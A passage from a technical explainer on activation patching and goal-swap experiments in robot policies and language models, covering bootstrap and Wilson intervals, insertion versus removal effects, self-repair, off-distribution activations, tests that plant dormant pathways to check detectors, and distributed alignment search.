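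There was also rarely a different goal to transfer. When the team let Motus act, it touched the same colour first under both instructions in 38 of 40 pairs, and it followed both instructions in only one pair. The team could tell which block the robot was approaching in 77 of the 80 predicted videos. It was always the block that Motus later touched, but in 46 videos it was the wrong one. The base and source videos showed different targets in only two conditions, both from the same starting arrangement, and there the patch shifted the preference 4.432 mm the wrong way. Most of these swaps therefore copied activations between two runs aimed at the same block. The policy π0.5, which followed both instructions in 29 of 40 pairs, would have been a better subject for a goal swap. Li and colleagues did not run the patched policy in closed loop, and they don't conclude that the predicted future has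 no influence on the goal.

### Intervals for small samples

Like the OpenVLA rollouts, the 80 Motus conditions are not independent, because they come from only 20 starting arrangements. Li and colleagues therefore calculated the confidence interval with a bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data. They resampled the 20 arrangements and kept each one's four conditions together. Resampling the 80 conditions separately would probably have made the interval too narrow.

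For simple success counts they used the Wilson interval. With k successes in n independent rollouts, p = k/n and z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Ten successes in 20 rollouts give an interval of 30% to 70%, and 50 in 100 give 40% to 60%. Unlike the familiar formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), this one doesn't shrink to a single point when every rollout fails.

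A recovery score needs more care because it divides one noisy average by another. In the 22% score for Motus, the denominator is the instruction's own effect, which could be anywhere from 0.7 to 5.3 mm. It is better to bootstrap the whole ratio, and to report the two effects separately if the denominator is close to zero.

### Damage, competing goals and partial goals

Lost competence is the easiest explanation to check. If the agent also stalls or wanders after control swaps, the patch is damaging it. If this happens only after goal swaps, the agent may be caught between two goals. *PatchBench* (2026) tests edited language models for wider damage with prompts close to the one that needed fixing and with MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. An experimenter could similarly check that a patched robot can still do unrelated tasks. The agent may also have lacked the competence before it was patched,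 as Motus shows.

Alternatively, the source goal may transfer intact but compete with the agent's existing preferences, which can be strong. Li and colleagues gave ten policies every possible target in the same starting state, and in 68% of states the robot moved the same object first regardless of the instruction. On three training tasks, the favoured object was the one handled first in the training demonstrations. Such competition tends to produce all-or-nothing results like swap B's.

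To find the cause of partial retargeting, researchers can sort the patched agent's rollouts by features of the situation, such as distance and side, and compare them with rollouts of an agent instructed normally to pursue the source goal. If both agents fail in the same situations, the swap has transferred the goal together with its usual weaknesses. If the patched agent fails in more situations, researchers can move the competing object farther away in small steps. An agent with a weak source goal should eventually switch to that goal, but at a greater distance than the normally instructed agent does.

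The site may also carry only part of the goal, as when a single patch in OpenVLA moved one component of the action. In a swap from a red ball to a blue box, patching a site that carries only colour may send the agent to a blue ball. The scoring should count this as another goal. Li and colleagues score each requested property separately for a similar reason. On a task that specified both a colour and a type of object, the robot first touched an object with only one of the two properties in 14 of 35 episodes. If a second site carries the missing property, patching both should send the agent to the blue box.

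### Inserting a goal and removing one

Several copies of the goal may exist in the network, as Arghal and colleagues suspect of their grid-walking model, and patching one leaves the others in place. Inserting a goal and removing one are different tests, and comparing them helps to find such copies. To insert the goal, the experimenter copies it into a run that lacks it and checks whether the agent starts to pursue it. Success shows that the site is sufficient. To remove the goal, the experimenter overwrites it in a run that has it and checks whether the agent stops pursuing it. If the agent stops, the site is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising, and they stress that one is not the mirror image of the other. With two sites, the results depend on how later layers combine them:

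| How the two sites work | Insert the goal at one site | Remove the goal from one site |
|---|---|---|
| Either site is enough | agent pursues the goal | no change |
| Both sites are needed | no change | agent stops pursuing the goal |

A goal swap inserts one goal and removes another in a single step. If either of two sites is enough to set the goal, patching only one leaves "blue" at one site and "red" at the other. The result then depends on how later layers resolve the conflict, and partial retargeting is one likely outcome. Testing insertion and removal separately avoids the conflict but requires a neutral run in which the agent has no goal.

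Grant and colleagues edited activations in runs with no instruction, which inserted a goal and restored the robots' choice of task. Their result is evidence that those activations are sufficient to produce that choice, but it doesn't show that a robot with a normal instruction depends on them.

Random noise is a poor substitute for a neutral run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, examined a well-known method that corrupts the input by adding noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than the original study used, the model could still give the right answer. An experimenter might then conclude that a site is unnecessary when in fact the corruption failed.

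### Effects that do not add up

The gap between inserting and removing has a precise meaning. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that

removal effect = insertion effect + interaction,

where the interaction measures how much the site's effect depends on the rest of the network. Calculating it takes four sets of rollouts. To continue the earlier example, suppose the robot reaches blue in:

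- 4 of 100 rollouts when the instruction is red,
- 84 when the instruction is blue,
- 44 when the instruction is red and the patch comes from a blue run,
- 74 when the instruction is blue and the patch comes from a red run.

Inserting "blue" adds 40 successes, but removing it eliminates only 10. The interaction is 84 − 44 − 74 + 4 = −30. A negative value means the site matters less when the rest of the network already has the goal, as one would expect if there are other copies of it. A positive value would mean the site matters more in that case.

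Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an extreme case in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". They measured how much higher the model scored "Mary" than "John". Inserting the output of one attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) raised this difference by 2.575, while removing the same head's output lowered it by only 0.294. The removal test alone would have made the head seem fairly unimportant.

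The interaction disappears if the later layers respond additively to both changes. Otherwise it tends to grow with the difference between the two runs. When the two prompts differed in a single word, ranking heads by insertion or by removal gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.10. This is another reason to change only the cue between runs where the test allows it.

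Groups of sites interact too, so their separate effects need not add up to their joint effect. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of the 26 heads known to do this task lowered the lead by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. When the 26 heads are intact, the other 118 help the model, and replacing them lowers the lead by 1.44. When the 26 have been replaced, the other 118 push the model towards the wrong name, and replacing them raises the lead by 1.08, so the interaction is −2.52.

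Patching sites one at a time can't reveal this in general. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) recommends testing for it directly by adding the two interventions that a single-site experiment leaves out. For goal sites A and B, the complete set is no patch, A alone, B alone, and both. If A alone adds 10 successes, B alone adds 15 and both add 75, then 50 of the 75 successes depend on patching the two together, and the sites may well hold copies of the same goal. If A adds 40, B adds 35 and both add 75, the sites contribute separately.

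Ten candidate sites have 1,013 possible groups of two or more, so testing every group soon becomes impractical. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) avoids this by removing a set of known components and looking for others whose importance grows as a result. The equivalent in a goal swap is to keep the first patch in place and patch each remaining site in turn. Any site that now has a larger effect than it did alone is a good candidate for another copy of the goal.

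### Later layers that push back

Even if no other copy exists, later layers may partly undo the edit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers delete a whole layer of a language model, later layers often make up for much of the loss. The paper uses a toy model to illustrate two ways this can happen, which it calls erasure and self-repair. In erasure, a later component always subtracts what an earlier one wrote, so deleting the earlier one makes no difference. In self-repair, the later component normally does nothing and takes over when the earlier one fails.

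Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They call any such compensation "self-repair" and measure it as the gap between the expected and actual effects. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but replacing its output lowers that score by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original loss, but averaging hid most of this variation. Possibly 30% of self-repair came from a step that rescales activations by their overall size. Removing one component usually shrinks that size, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had any single explanation.

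Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model carried 53–57% of the effect on the answer. They then moved those neurons in steps from their normal value (λ = 1) to the value for the opposite statement (λ = −1) and measured how much each later unit contributed to the answer. For 68 of the 81 later units they tested, the contribution was close to a straight line:

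contribution = own effect + γλ.

For 52 of these units γ was negative, so they oppose the main neurons even when nobody has intervened. Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. Deleting the main neurons only releases this opposition, and no backup has to switch on. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others fairly well, explaining 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model. The evidence covers one task and one answer position, so self-repair elsewhere may still have several causes.

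If Ahmad and colleagues are right, counterweights are a poor explanation for a partial goal swap, because they push against the source goal in an ordinary run just as they do after a patch. The recovery score is measured against the effect of changing the input, which therefore already includes the counterweights. A backup that reacts only when one site conflicts with the rest of the network would, however, lower the score.

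Varying the strength of the patch helps to tell the two apart. The experimenter can blend the base and source activations, going from 0% to 100% source in steps of 25%, and plot a continuous score. A straight line fits a constant counterweight, while a bend suggests that something switches on. In Motus, the half-strength patch produced only 7% of the full patch's shift in preference, but both intervals are too wide to tell whether this is a bend. The experimenter can also hold the suspected later components at their unpatched values. If the swap then works better, those components were cancelling it. Only the suspected components should be frozen, because freezing whole layers could block the goal's normal route to the action.

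Some of the pushback comes from the very next layer. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just written. It cancels some directions almost completely and strengthens others. When they amplified a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, roughly in proportion. A patch to one layer's output may therefore have mostly disappeared a layer later. The experimenter can check by measuring how much of the difference between the base and source runs remains there.

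Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this correction may explain why steering often needs very strong edits, since the correction starts to weaken once a layer's output is more than twice its normal size. Amplifying a goal patch might overcome it in the same way. But a stronger edit is also more likely to succeed through a pathway that natural inputs never use, a problem that Liu and Chen (2026) study in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. It is safer to first try patching the full residual stream one layer later, at normal strength.

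## Activations the network would not produce by itself

A goal swap creates an internal state that no input produced, with part of it taken from the source run and the rest from the base run. Researchers call a state off-distribution if the network doesn't produce it on any natural input. The later layers turn the mixed state into an action. If they react to it in a way they never do in ordinary runs, the agent may walk to the blue object, but we can't learn from this how it normally pursues blue objects.

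### How two natural states combine into an unnatural one

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant and colleagues use a circle to show that even a very simple patch can cause this. Suppose a site holds only two numbers, so that each activation is a point on a sheet of paper, and the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, the source run's point is at the right-hand edge, (r, 0), and the base run's point is at the top edge, (0, r). A patch that copies the first number and keeps the second produces the point (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

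√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r.

This is 41% farther out than any natural activation. Each number is ordinary by itself, but the network never produces the two together.

Combining less extreme points can also give a result outside the disc. For two points picked at random from the disc, this happens about one time in ten. If the natural activations lie only on the rim, as they might for a compass direction, almost every such patch misses them. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape that avoids the problem is a box whose sides line up with the patched numbers. In a box, each number can take any of its values whatever the others are, so every combination is natural. A partial patch is therefore safe to the extent that the copied values vary independently of the rest.

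Copying both numbers would give a point that the network did produce. This is a good reason to prefer a whole-state patch, which copies everything at a site. But the site is only one part of the network, and the copied activations may be inconsistent with those elsewhere.

### When the copied goal contradicts the rest of the run

Suppose the base run's cue is "red" and the experimenter copies activations from a run with the cue "blue" into one token position halfway through the network. The cue tokens still encode "red", and later layers can use them. If the room in the "blue" run had a different layout, the copied activations may also encode where the blue object was in that room, while the base run's image tokens encode a different location. The agent's history can also conflict with the new goal, as when a robot is already holding the red block. In an ordinary run with the goal "blue",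 the cue, layout and history would all be consistent with that goal.

The interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure, which is the gap between the effects of inserting and removing a component, gives some idea of how much such a mismatch can matter. They prove an upper limit for it:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (maximum curvature of the later layers).

Here δ_M is the difference between the two runs in the patched component's output, and δ_B is the difference in everything that bypasses it. Halving both differences cuts the limit to a quarter. When the team gradually blended one run's activations into the other's for six attention heads in GPT-2 small, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

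Two runs in the same room that differ only in the cue give the least conflict. But the experimenter needs to change the layout to tell a goal from a location, and this makes the patched state less natural, so it seems sensible to run both kinds of pair. If the swap works in the same room but fails across layouts, the site may carry a location rather than a goal, or the conflict may have disrupted the agent. Control swaps that change the layout but not the goal can help distinguish these explanations, because they introduce much of the same conflict.

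Requiring the patched state to match a natural one exactly would be too strict. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove under fairly mild assumptions that steering a language model almost surely produces a state that no prompt can produce. They also show that if a vector is chosen to make the state at one token position match another prompt's state exactly, much as a whole-state patch does, the state at the next position almost surely fails to match. The main reason is that prompts are countable, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and nearly any edit misses them all. Since this includes edits far too small to affect the output, it is more useful to ask which departures from natural states affect the conclusion.

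### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations harmless if the later computation ignores it. The simplest case is a layer that multiplies its input h by a matrix of weights W. A change δ has no effect if

W(h + δ) = Wh, which means that Wδ = 0.

The changes that satisfy this condition make up the null-space of W. For example, a neuron that adds two activations gives the same result if one rises by 2 and the other falls by 2. The same idea applies to all the later layers together. If ψ is everything the network computes after the site, a change v is harmless when ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every natural activation x that the experimenter cares about.

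A pernicious divergence produces behaviour through a dormant pathway, a route through the network that natural inputs don't activate. Grant and colleagues build a small example with two classes, which could stand for the goals "blue" and "red". Four activations, h₁ to h₄, feed into three units, and the network chooses blue if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. The third unit outputs h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, or zero if that sum is negative, and it outputs zero on every natural input.

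The patch is a mean-difference patch, which adds the average difference between blue runs and red runs to a red run. In the example, that difference is the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The fixed vector that redirected OpenVLA at layer 8 was also a mean-difference patch.

| Run | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, first input | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
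| Blue, second input | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red, first input | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, second input | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, first input, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red, second input, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched runs choose blue, so the patch gets a perfect score. The first run chooses blue only through unit 3, because the patch pushes the fourth activation below zero, which never happens in natural runs. The second uses unit 1, as natural blue runs do. If the experimenter moves the first run's patched state to the nearest mixture of the two natural blue states, which is their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), all three units output zero and the network no longer chooses blue.

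A patch can also cause a change that appears only in other situations, which Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change. They add a third possible answer and a context signal to the example. The patched network still chooses blue when the signal is below 0.75, but chooses the third answer when it is above. In an unpatched network, a signal of 0.9 would not change the answer. An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss the switch to the third answer and report a clean swap.

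Whether this matters depends on the claim. If a vector reliably sends a robot to the blue block only through a dormant pathway, the vector can still control the robot, but the result doesn't show that the robot normally stores its goal at that site. Even a null-space change is harmless only for some claims. In the neuron that adds two activations, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the sum correct but would mislead someone studying what each activation contributes.

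### How far common methods stray

Grant and colleagues tested how common such departures are by applying three methods to language models and comparing the resulting activations with natural ones. They measured the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance that the points in one set would have to move to match the other set. As a baseline, they measured the same distance between two sets of natural activations.

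- **Mean-difference patching** in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 100 contexts.
- **Sparse autoencoders** in the same model, on 2,000 activations that the autoencoder had taken apart and rebuilt.
- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)**, which trains the directions of a subspace patch so that the patched network gives the predicted output, on 1,000 patched activations from a language model with 7 billion weights.

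All three methods produced activations farther from the natural ones than the baseline did, even though such patches often score very well on behaviour. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong, because the measured distance includes harmless differences.

They also tried to reduce the distance by adding a term to DAS's training objective that penalises a patched activation for differing, in position or direction, from the average natural activation with the intended values. For a swap from red to blue, that would be the average over ordinary runs with the base run's layout and the goal "blue". In the language model, a small weight on this term reduced the divergence without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy.

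One experiment, on a synthetic task with ten classes, trained patches using only a version of the divergence-reducing term, with no training on behaviour. Divergence along the two dimensions that mattered fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The patches also worked better on classes absent from their training. Across 30 trained patches, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on new classes. This is some evidence that natural-looking patches generalise better, though only in a very simple setting. The term reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and the small amount that remains can still activate a dormant pathway.

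### Planting dormant pathways to test the detectors

In a real network, nobody knows which successful patches worked for the wrong reason, so it is hard to tell whether a warning sign is reliable. Liu and Chen solved this by planting dormant pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small (124 million weights) to Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion). They ran 1,405,500 interventions on 928 set-ups, more than a quarter of which had no planted pathway.

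In one task, the models had to continue "The keys near the cabinet" with either "are" or "is". In the other, the gender task, they had to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with either "he" or "she". A successful intervention makes the model output the source sentence's answer.

To plant a pathway, Liu and Chen chose a direction in the activity of a later layer and found the highest value it reached on any benchmark sentence. They added a unit that switches on only above that value, so it stays off on every benchmark sentence and leaves the model's answers unchanged. A patch that pushes the activity past the threshold turns the unit on, which pushes the model towards one of the answers or some other word. Each set-up with planted pathways had 24 such units. Half responded to directions in which natural activity varies a lot, so that a patch could trigger them by overshooting.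 The other half responded to directions in which it hardly varies, modelled on an earlier construction by Makelov and colleagues.

Liu and Chen could then test each patch with the pathways on and off. If a patch worked only with them on, it had worked through the wrong mechanism.

Each detector's score is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A score of 0.21 means the detector rates the genuine success as more suspicious 79% of the time.

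The obvious detector measures how far the patched activation is from natural activations at the same site. One version uses the distance to the nearest natural activation, and another uses the distance from a flat surface fitted to the patched activation's natural neighbours. On the gender task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger one.

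Their own detector instead records, for each neuron in the later layers, the range of values in natural runs that gave the same answer as the patched run. It then reruns the patched model with every later neuron clamped to its range and measures how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears. A harmless change in the null space scores zero because it doesn't affect the later neurons. In a synthetic test, distance measures set to catch 90% of pernicious patches also flagged at least 93% of the harmless null-space ones, while clamping flagged none.

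Some pathways used the new units directly, some drove one existing neuron, and some spread their effect over 64 neurons. In all of these, individual neurons go outside their natural range. Liu and Chen also built in-range pathways, which act through 128 neurons and keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination of activations is unusual. The table gives the range of AUROC scores over the four models and both tasks.

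| Detector | Pathways visible in single neurons | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation at the site | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance at the site, adjusted for natural variation in each direction | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activity towards nearby natural activity, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

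The high scores for clamping partly follow from the setup, as Liu and Chen acknowledge, because these pathways cause exactly the out-of-range activity that clamping removes. The in-range pathways are the real test. On those, clamping scored 0.94 for GPT-2 small on the "is" or "are" task, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. First moving the later activity towards nearby natural activity usually raised the scores, to between 0.73 and 0.85 in three of the four in-range cases with the largest models. On the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B, the result was still no better than guessing.

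Grant and colleagues give an example in which individually natural activations combine to produce a misleading result. A layer computes y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and on natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so they cancel and only h₃ and h₄ affect y. The activations are 1, 1, 1, 1 in the base run, giving y = 1, and 3, 3, −1, −1 in the source run, giving y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the source run into the base run produces 1, 3, 1, 1 and y = −1. The patch reproduces the source run's output exactly, even though h₂ normally has no effect on the output. A range check on h₂ would not detect the problem, since 3 is a natural value for it. Grant and colleagues think perfect cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

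### How often unmodified models show the problem

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the four models without planted pathways. They counted a successful intervention as suspicious if clamping removed more than the model's typical preference for an answer. None of the successes were suspicious in any combination of model and task when they used full patches, which copy the whole activation at one position. At most 0.2% were suspicious with mean-difference patches, even though some of these patches added as much as five times the natural difference. The highest figure for ordinary DAS was 0.8%.

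The exception was a form of DAS that Liu and Chen barred from using the direction that ordinary DAS had found and the directions with the most natural variation. When they excluded just one direction of high natural variation in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of this method's 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task were suspicious. The patch rarely succeeded, and clamping might overstate the problem if later layers compensate for the change. The 49 successes may have used the wrong mechanism, but nobody can confirm this without a planted pathway.

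The low figures are encouraging for whole-state goal swaps, but they include only cases the test can detect. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to wrong-mechanism successes in the planted models, it detected 80–94% of those visible in single neurons but at most 2.6% of the in-range ones. The unmodified models could therefore rely on in-range combinations quite often without the test detecting it.

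The test also covers only one kind of neuron at the last token position, so it would miss a dormant pathway that runs through attention or acts at another position. This matters here because a goal copied into an instruction token has to travel through attention to reach the action. None of the tasks involved an agent choosing actions in an environment.

### Prefer natural values, and vary the strength

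The most natural source for a patch is a single real run that matches the base run in everything the experiment doesn't need to change. Averages and multiples of activations don't come from a single real run. For instance, the offsets added to the Heist agent's layers didn't come from any run. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that an edit can work well even when it is very different from the change the network makes itself. They studied vectors that make a language model carry out a task, such as putting verbs into the past tense or translating English into Spanish. In one Qwen model and one Llama model, the effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the natural change at the same site. They produced 54% and 82% of the effect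 of a reference patch, but less than 2% when scaled down to natural size. In the Qwen model, three other vectors of the same large size worked at least as well as the intended one, so the effect was weak evidence about the intended vector's content.

Copying the natural activation at that one layer also had almost no effect. The reference patch had replaced the last token's activations at every later layer, including the final one, so it was guaranteed to produce the source run's answer. A natural patch that fails may replace too few activations, so patching more of them is a better next step than scaling up the patch until the output changes. A large displacement isn't proof of a dormant pathway, because most of it may have no effect on the later layers.

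An experimenter can learn more by trying several strengths and reporting each as a multiple of the natural difference between the runs. An effect that appears gradually below 100% of that difference is more reassuring than one that appears suddenly at 500%. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reasonably compares patches above natural strength only by their order and doesn't interpret the size of their effects. It also reports how far its patched states are from natural ones and repeats the intervention in several contexts, as Grant and colleagues recommend.

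Patching at strengths below 100% can still produce unnatural activations, because even a half-and-half blend of two natural states may be unnatural, as the average of the two blue states was. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares two ways to move between natural states in tasks such as working out which day is four days after Monday. Moving in a straight line took the model's outputs far from natural ones, while following a curve fitted to the natural activations kept them close. In the blending test for backups and counterweights, a bend in the response might therefore come from a backup switching on, or only from the blend crossing an unnatural region.

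### Inspect the later layers

Many tools check only the patched site. The software in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) flags a patch if its activation is far from natural ones, then labels it harmless if the effect is small and pernicious if the effect is large. A goal swap is meant to have a large effect, so a genuine success with an unusual activation would be labeled pernicious. A patch close to natural activations would pass, although Liu and Chen found that patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were often the closer ones. Nadaf describes the tool as only a partial remedy.

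A more ambitious approach is to correct the edited activation. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), Luo, Feng and colleagues trained a diffusion model on one billion activations from a language model. Their method adds noise to an edited activation, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. This moves the activation back towards natural ones while keeping most of its meaning. Steered text was more fluent for the same strength of steering effect. But the diffusion model handles one token's activations at a time, so it can't detect a conflict between a copied goal and the layout stored at other positions.

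To adapt the clamping test to a goal swap, the experimenter first records the range of each later-layer neuron's activations while the unpatched agent pursues the source goal in rooms like the base room. The recordings should cover many rooms and time steps, or the ranges will be too narrow. The experimenter then repeats the swap with those neurons clamped to their recorded ranges. If the agent still walks to blue, the swap didn't depend on extreme values in those neurons. If it no longer walks to blue, the experimenter should check which neurons mattered before drawing any conclusion about the goal, because clamping can also disrupt an unpatched network.

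### Look for side effects and test new situations

If a patched network gets worse at things the patch wasn't meant to affect, its activations may be ones it would not produce by itself. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that increasing the strength of a steering vector inevitably lowered scores on MMLU. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combines eleven side effects into one score and finds that they generally grow as steering becomes more effective. Without access to the later layers, an experimenter can still test the network on unrelated tasks, or check whether a patched agent avoids walls and finishes about as quickly as an agent given the ordinary instruction. Passing these tests is weak evidence that the activations are ordinary, because a patch can produce the right behaviour through a dormant pathway without damaging anything the experimenter tests. Some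 weak steering even improved performance on measures it wasn't meant to affect.

A more informative test is to change the situation after the patch and see whether the agent responds correctly. Shih and colleagues did this with a language model they had trained to track the state of a small puzzle. They edited the model's internal record of the current state and left the written text alone. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of a similar kind. When they changed the next move, the answer usually changed to match. They also copied in a state from a run whose own next answer was wrong for the current move. In the first version, the model followed the current move 80% of the time and gave the copied run's answer 20%.

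For a goal swap, the experimenter can move the blue object after patching, or put a wall in the way. A dormant pathway that only pushes the agent to the right is unlikely to take it around several obstacles to an object that keeps moving, so success in a long closed-loop test is better evidence than a choice between two words. The patch could still act through a pathway the network doesn't normally use, which then activates the mechanism it does normally use to pursue goals. The agent would behave perfectly, and the experimenter would be right that the network can pursue the blue object but wrong about where it normally stores that goal.

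## Learned subspaces that overstate the goal's role

A whole-state patch works well when the site holds little besides the goal, but the site often holds much more. In the middle layers of a language model agent, the same activations may encode the goal, the layout and the beginnings of a plan, so copying all of them into the base run transfers the source run's layout as well as its goal. A subspace patch would copy only the goal, if the experimenter knew which directions to copy. Researchers usually find these directions by training, but training that rewards redirecting the agent may find directions with a larger effect than the network's own goal signal, or directions that work at a site where the network has no goal signal.

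### Copying a direction instead of neurons

Copying a few selected neurons seldom isolates one variable, because a neuron can contribute to several. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, x and y, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons hold

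h₁ = 0.94x − 0.34y and h₂ = 0.34x + 0.94y,

and the output is "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. In the base run, x = 0 and y = 1, so the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94. Copying x from a source run in which both inputs are 1 should change the output to "true". But copying the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and copying the second gives −0.34 + 1.28 = 0.94, so the output stays "false" both times.

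The network keeps x separate from y along a direction that involves both neurons. Raising x by 1 adds 0.94 to the first neuron and 0.34 to the second, whatever y is. Copying along this direction gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the output is "true". This patch works equally well from a source run with y = 0, whereas copying both neurons from that run would also overwrite y. If x were the goal and y the layout, the patch would transfer the goal without changing the layout.

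For a direction v of length 1, the patch is

h_patched = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b) v,

where h_b and h_s are the activations at the site in the base and source runs. The product v·h measures how far the activations extend along v. The patch gives the base run the source run's value of this one number and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. To copy k directions at right angles to each other, the experimenter makes them the columns of a matrix P and uses

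h_patched = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b).

When k equals the number of activations at the site, this becomes a whole-state patch.

### Training the directions

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, finds the directions by gradient descent. The steps below apply it to an agent that can pursue a red, blue or green object.

1. Choose a site and a number of directions, k.
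2. Start with a random rotation of the activations at that site, and reserve the first k rotated coordinates for the goal.
3. Draw a base run and a source run with different goals and, ideally, different rooms. Use the causal model to work out the right answer, which is the first move towards the source run's goal in the base run's room.
4. Rotate both runs' activations, replace the base run's first k coordinates with the source run's, rotate back and run the later layers.
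5. Calculate the loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the patched network gives to the right answer. This loss is the cross-entropy.
6. Adjust the rotation slightly to lower the loss, keep the network's own weights fixed, and repeat with new pairs.
7. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that were not part of the training.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version called Boundless DAS, which also learns how many directions to use.

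A perfect score may not establish what the directions encode. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They looked for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". They reached 100% accuracy, but found that the supposed variable consisted of the identities of the two words, stored side by side. Directions that seem to hold the goal "blue ball" could similarly hold the words of the cue.

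A second weakness is that the loss measures only whether the patched agent makes the right move, not how the patch causes that move.

### A direction that imitates the working unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a three-unit network to show what can go wrong. The network takes in a number x and outputs the same number. Its units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. Unit 1 is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but stays at 0 on every input. Only unit 3 carries x to the output.

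Suppose x = 1 stands for the goal "red" and x = 5 for "blue". The base run's goal is red and the source run's goal is blue.

| Copied from the source run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three units | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Unit 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| An equal mixture of units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

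Copying unit 1 or unit 2 alone doesn't change the output, but copying along the direction halfway between them, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), changes it from 1 to 5. The two runs differ by 4 in unit 1, and the patch turns this difference into an increase of 2 in each unit. Unit 1 has no effect on the output, but unit 2 counts double, so increasing it by 2 raises the output by 4. Unit 3, which normally carries the goal, still holds "red".

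In the terms that Grant and colleagues use, the value in unit 2 is a divergence, because natural inputs never vary it.

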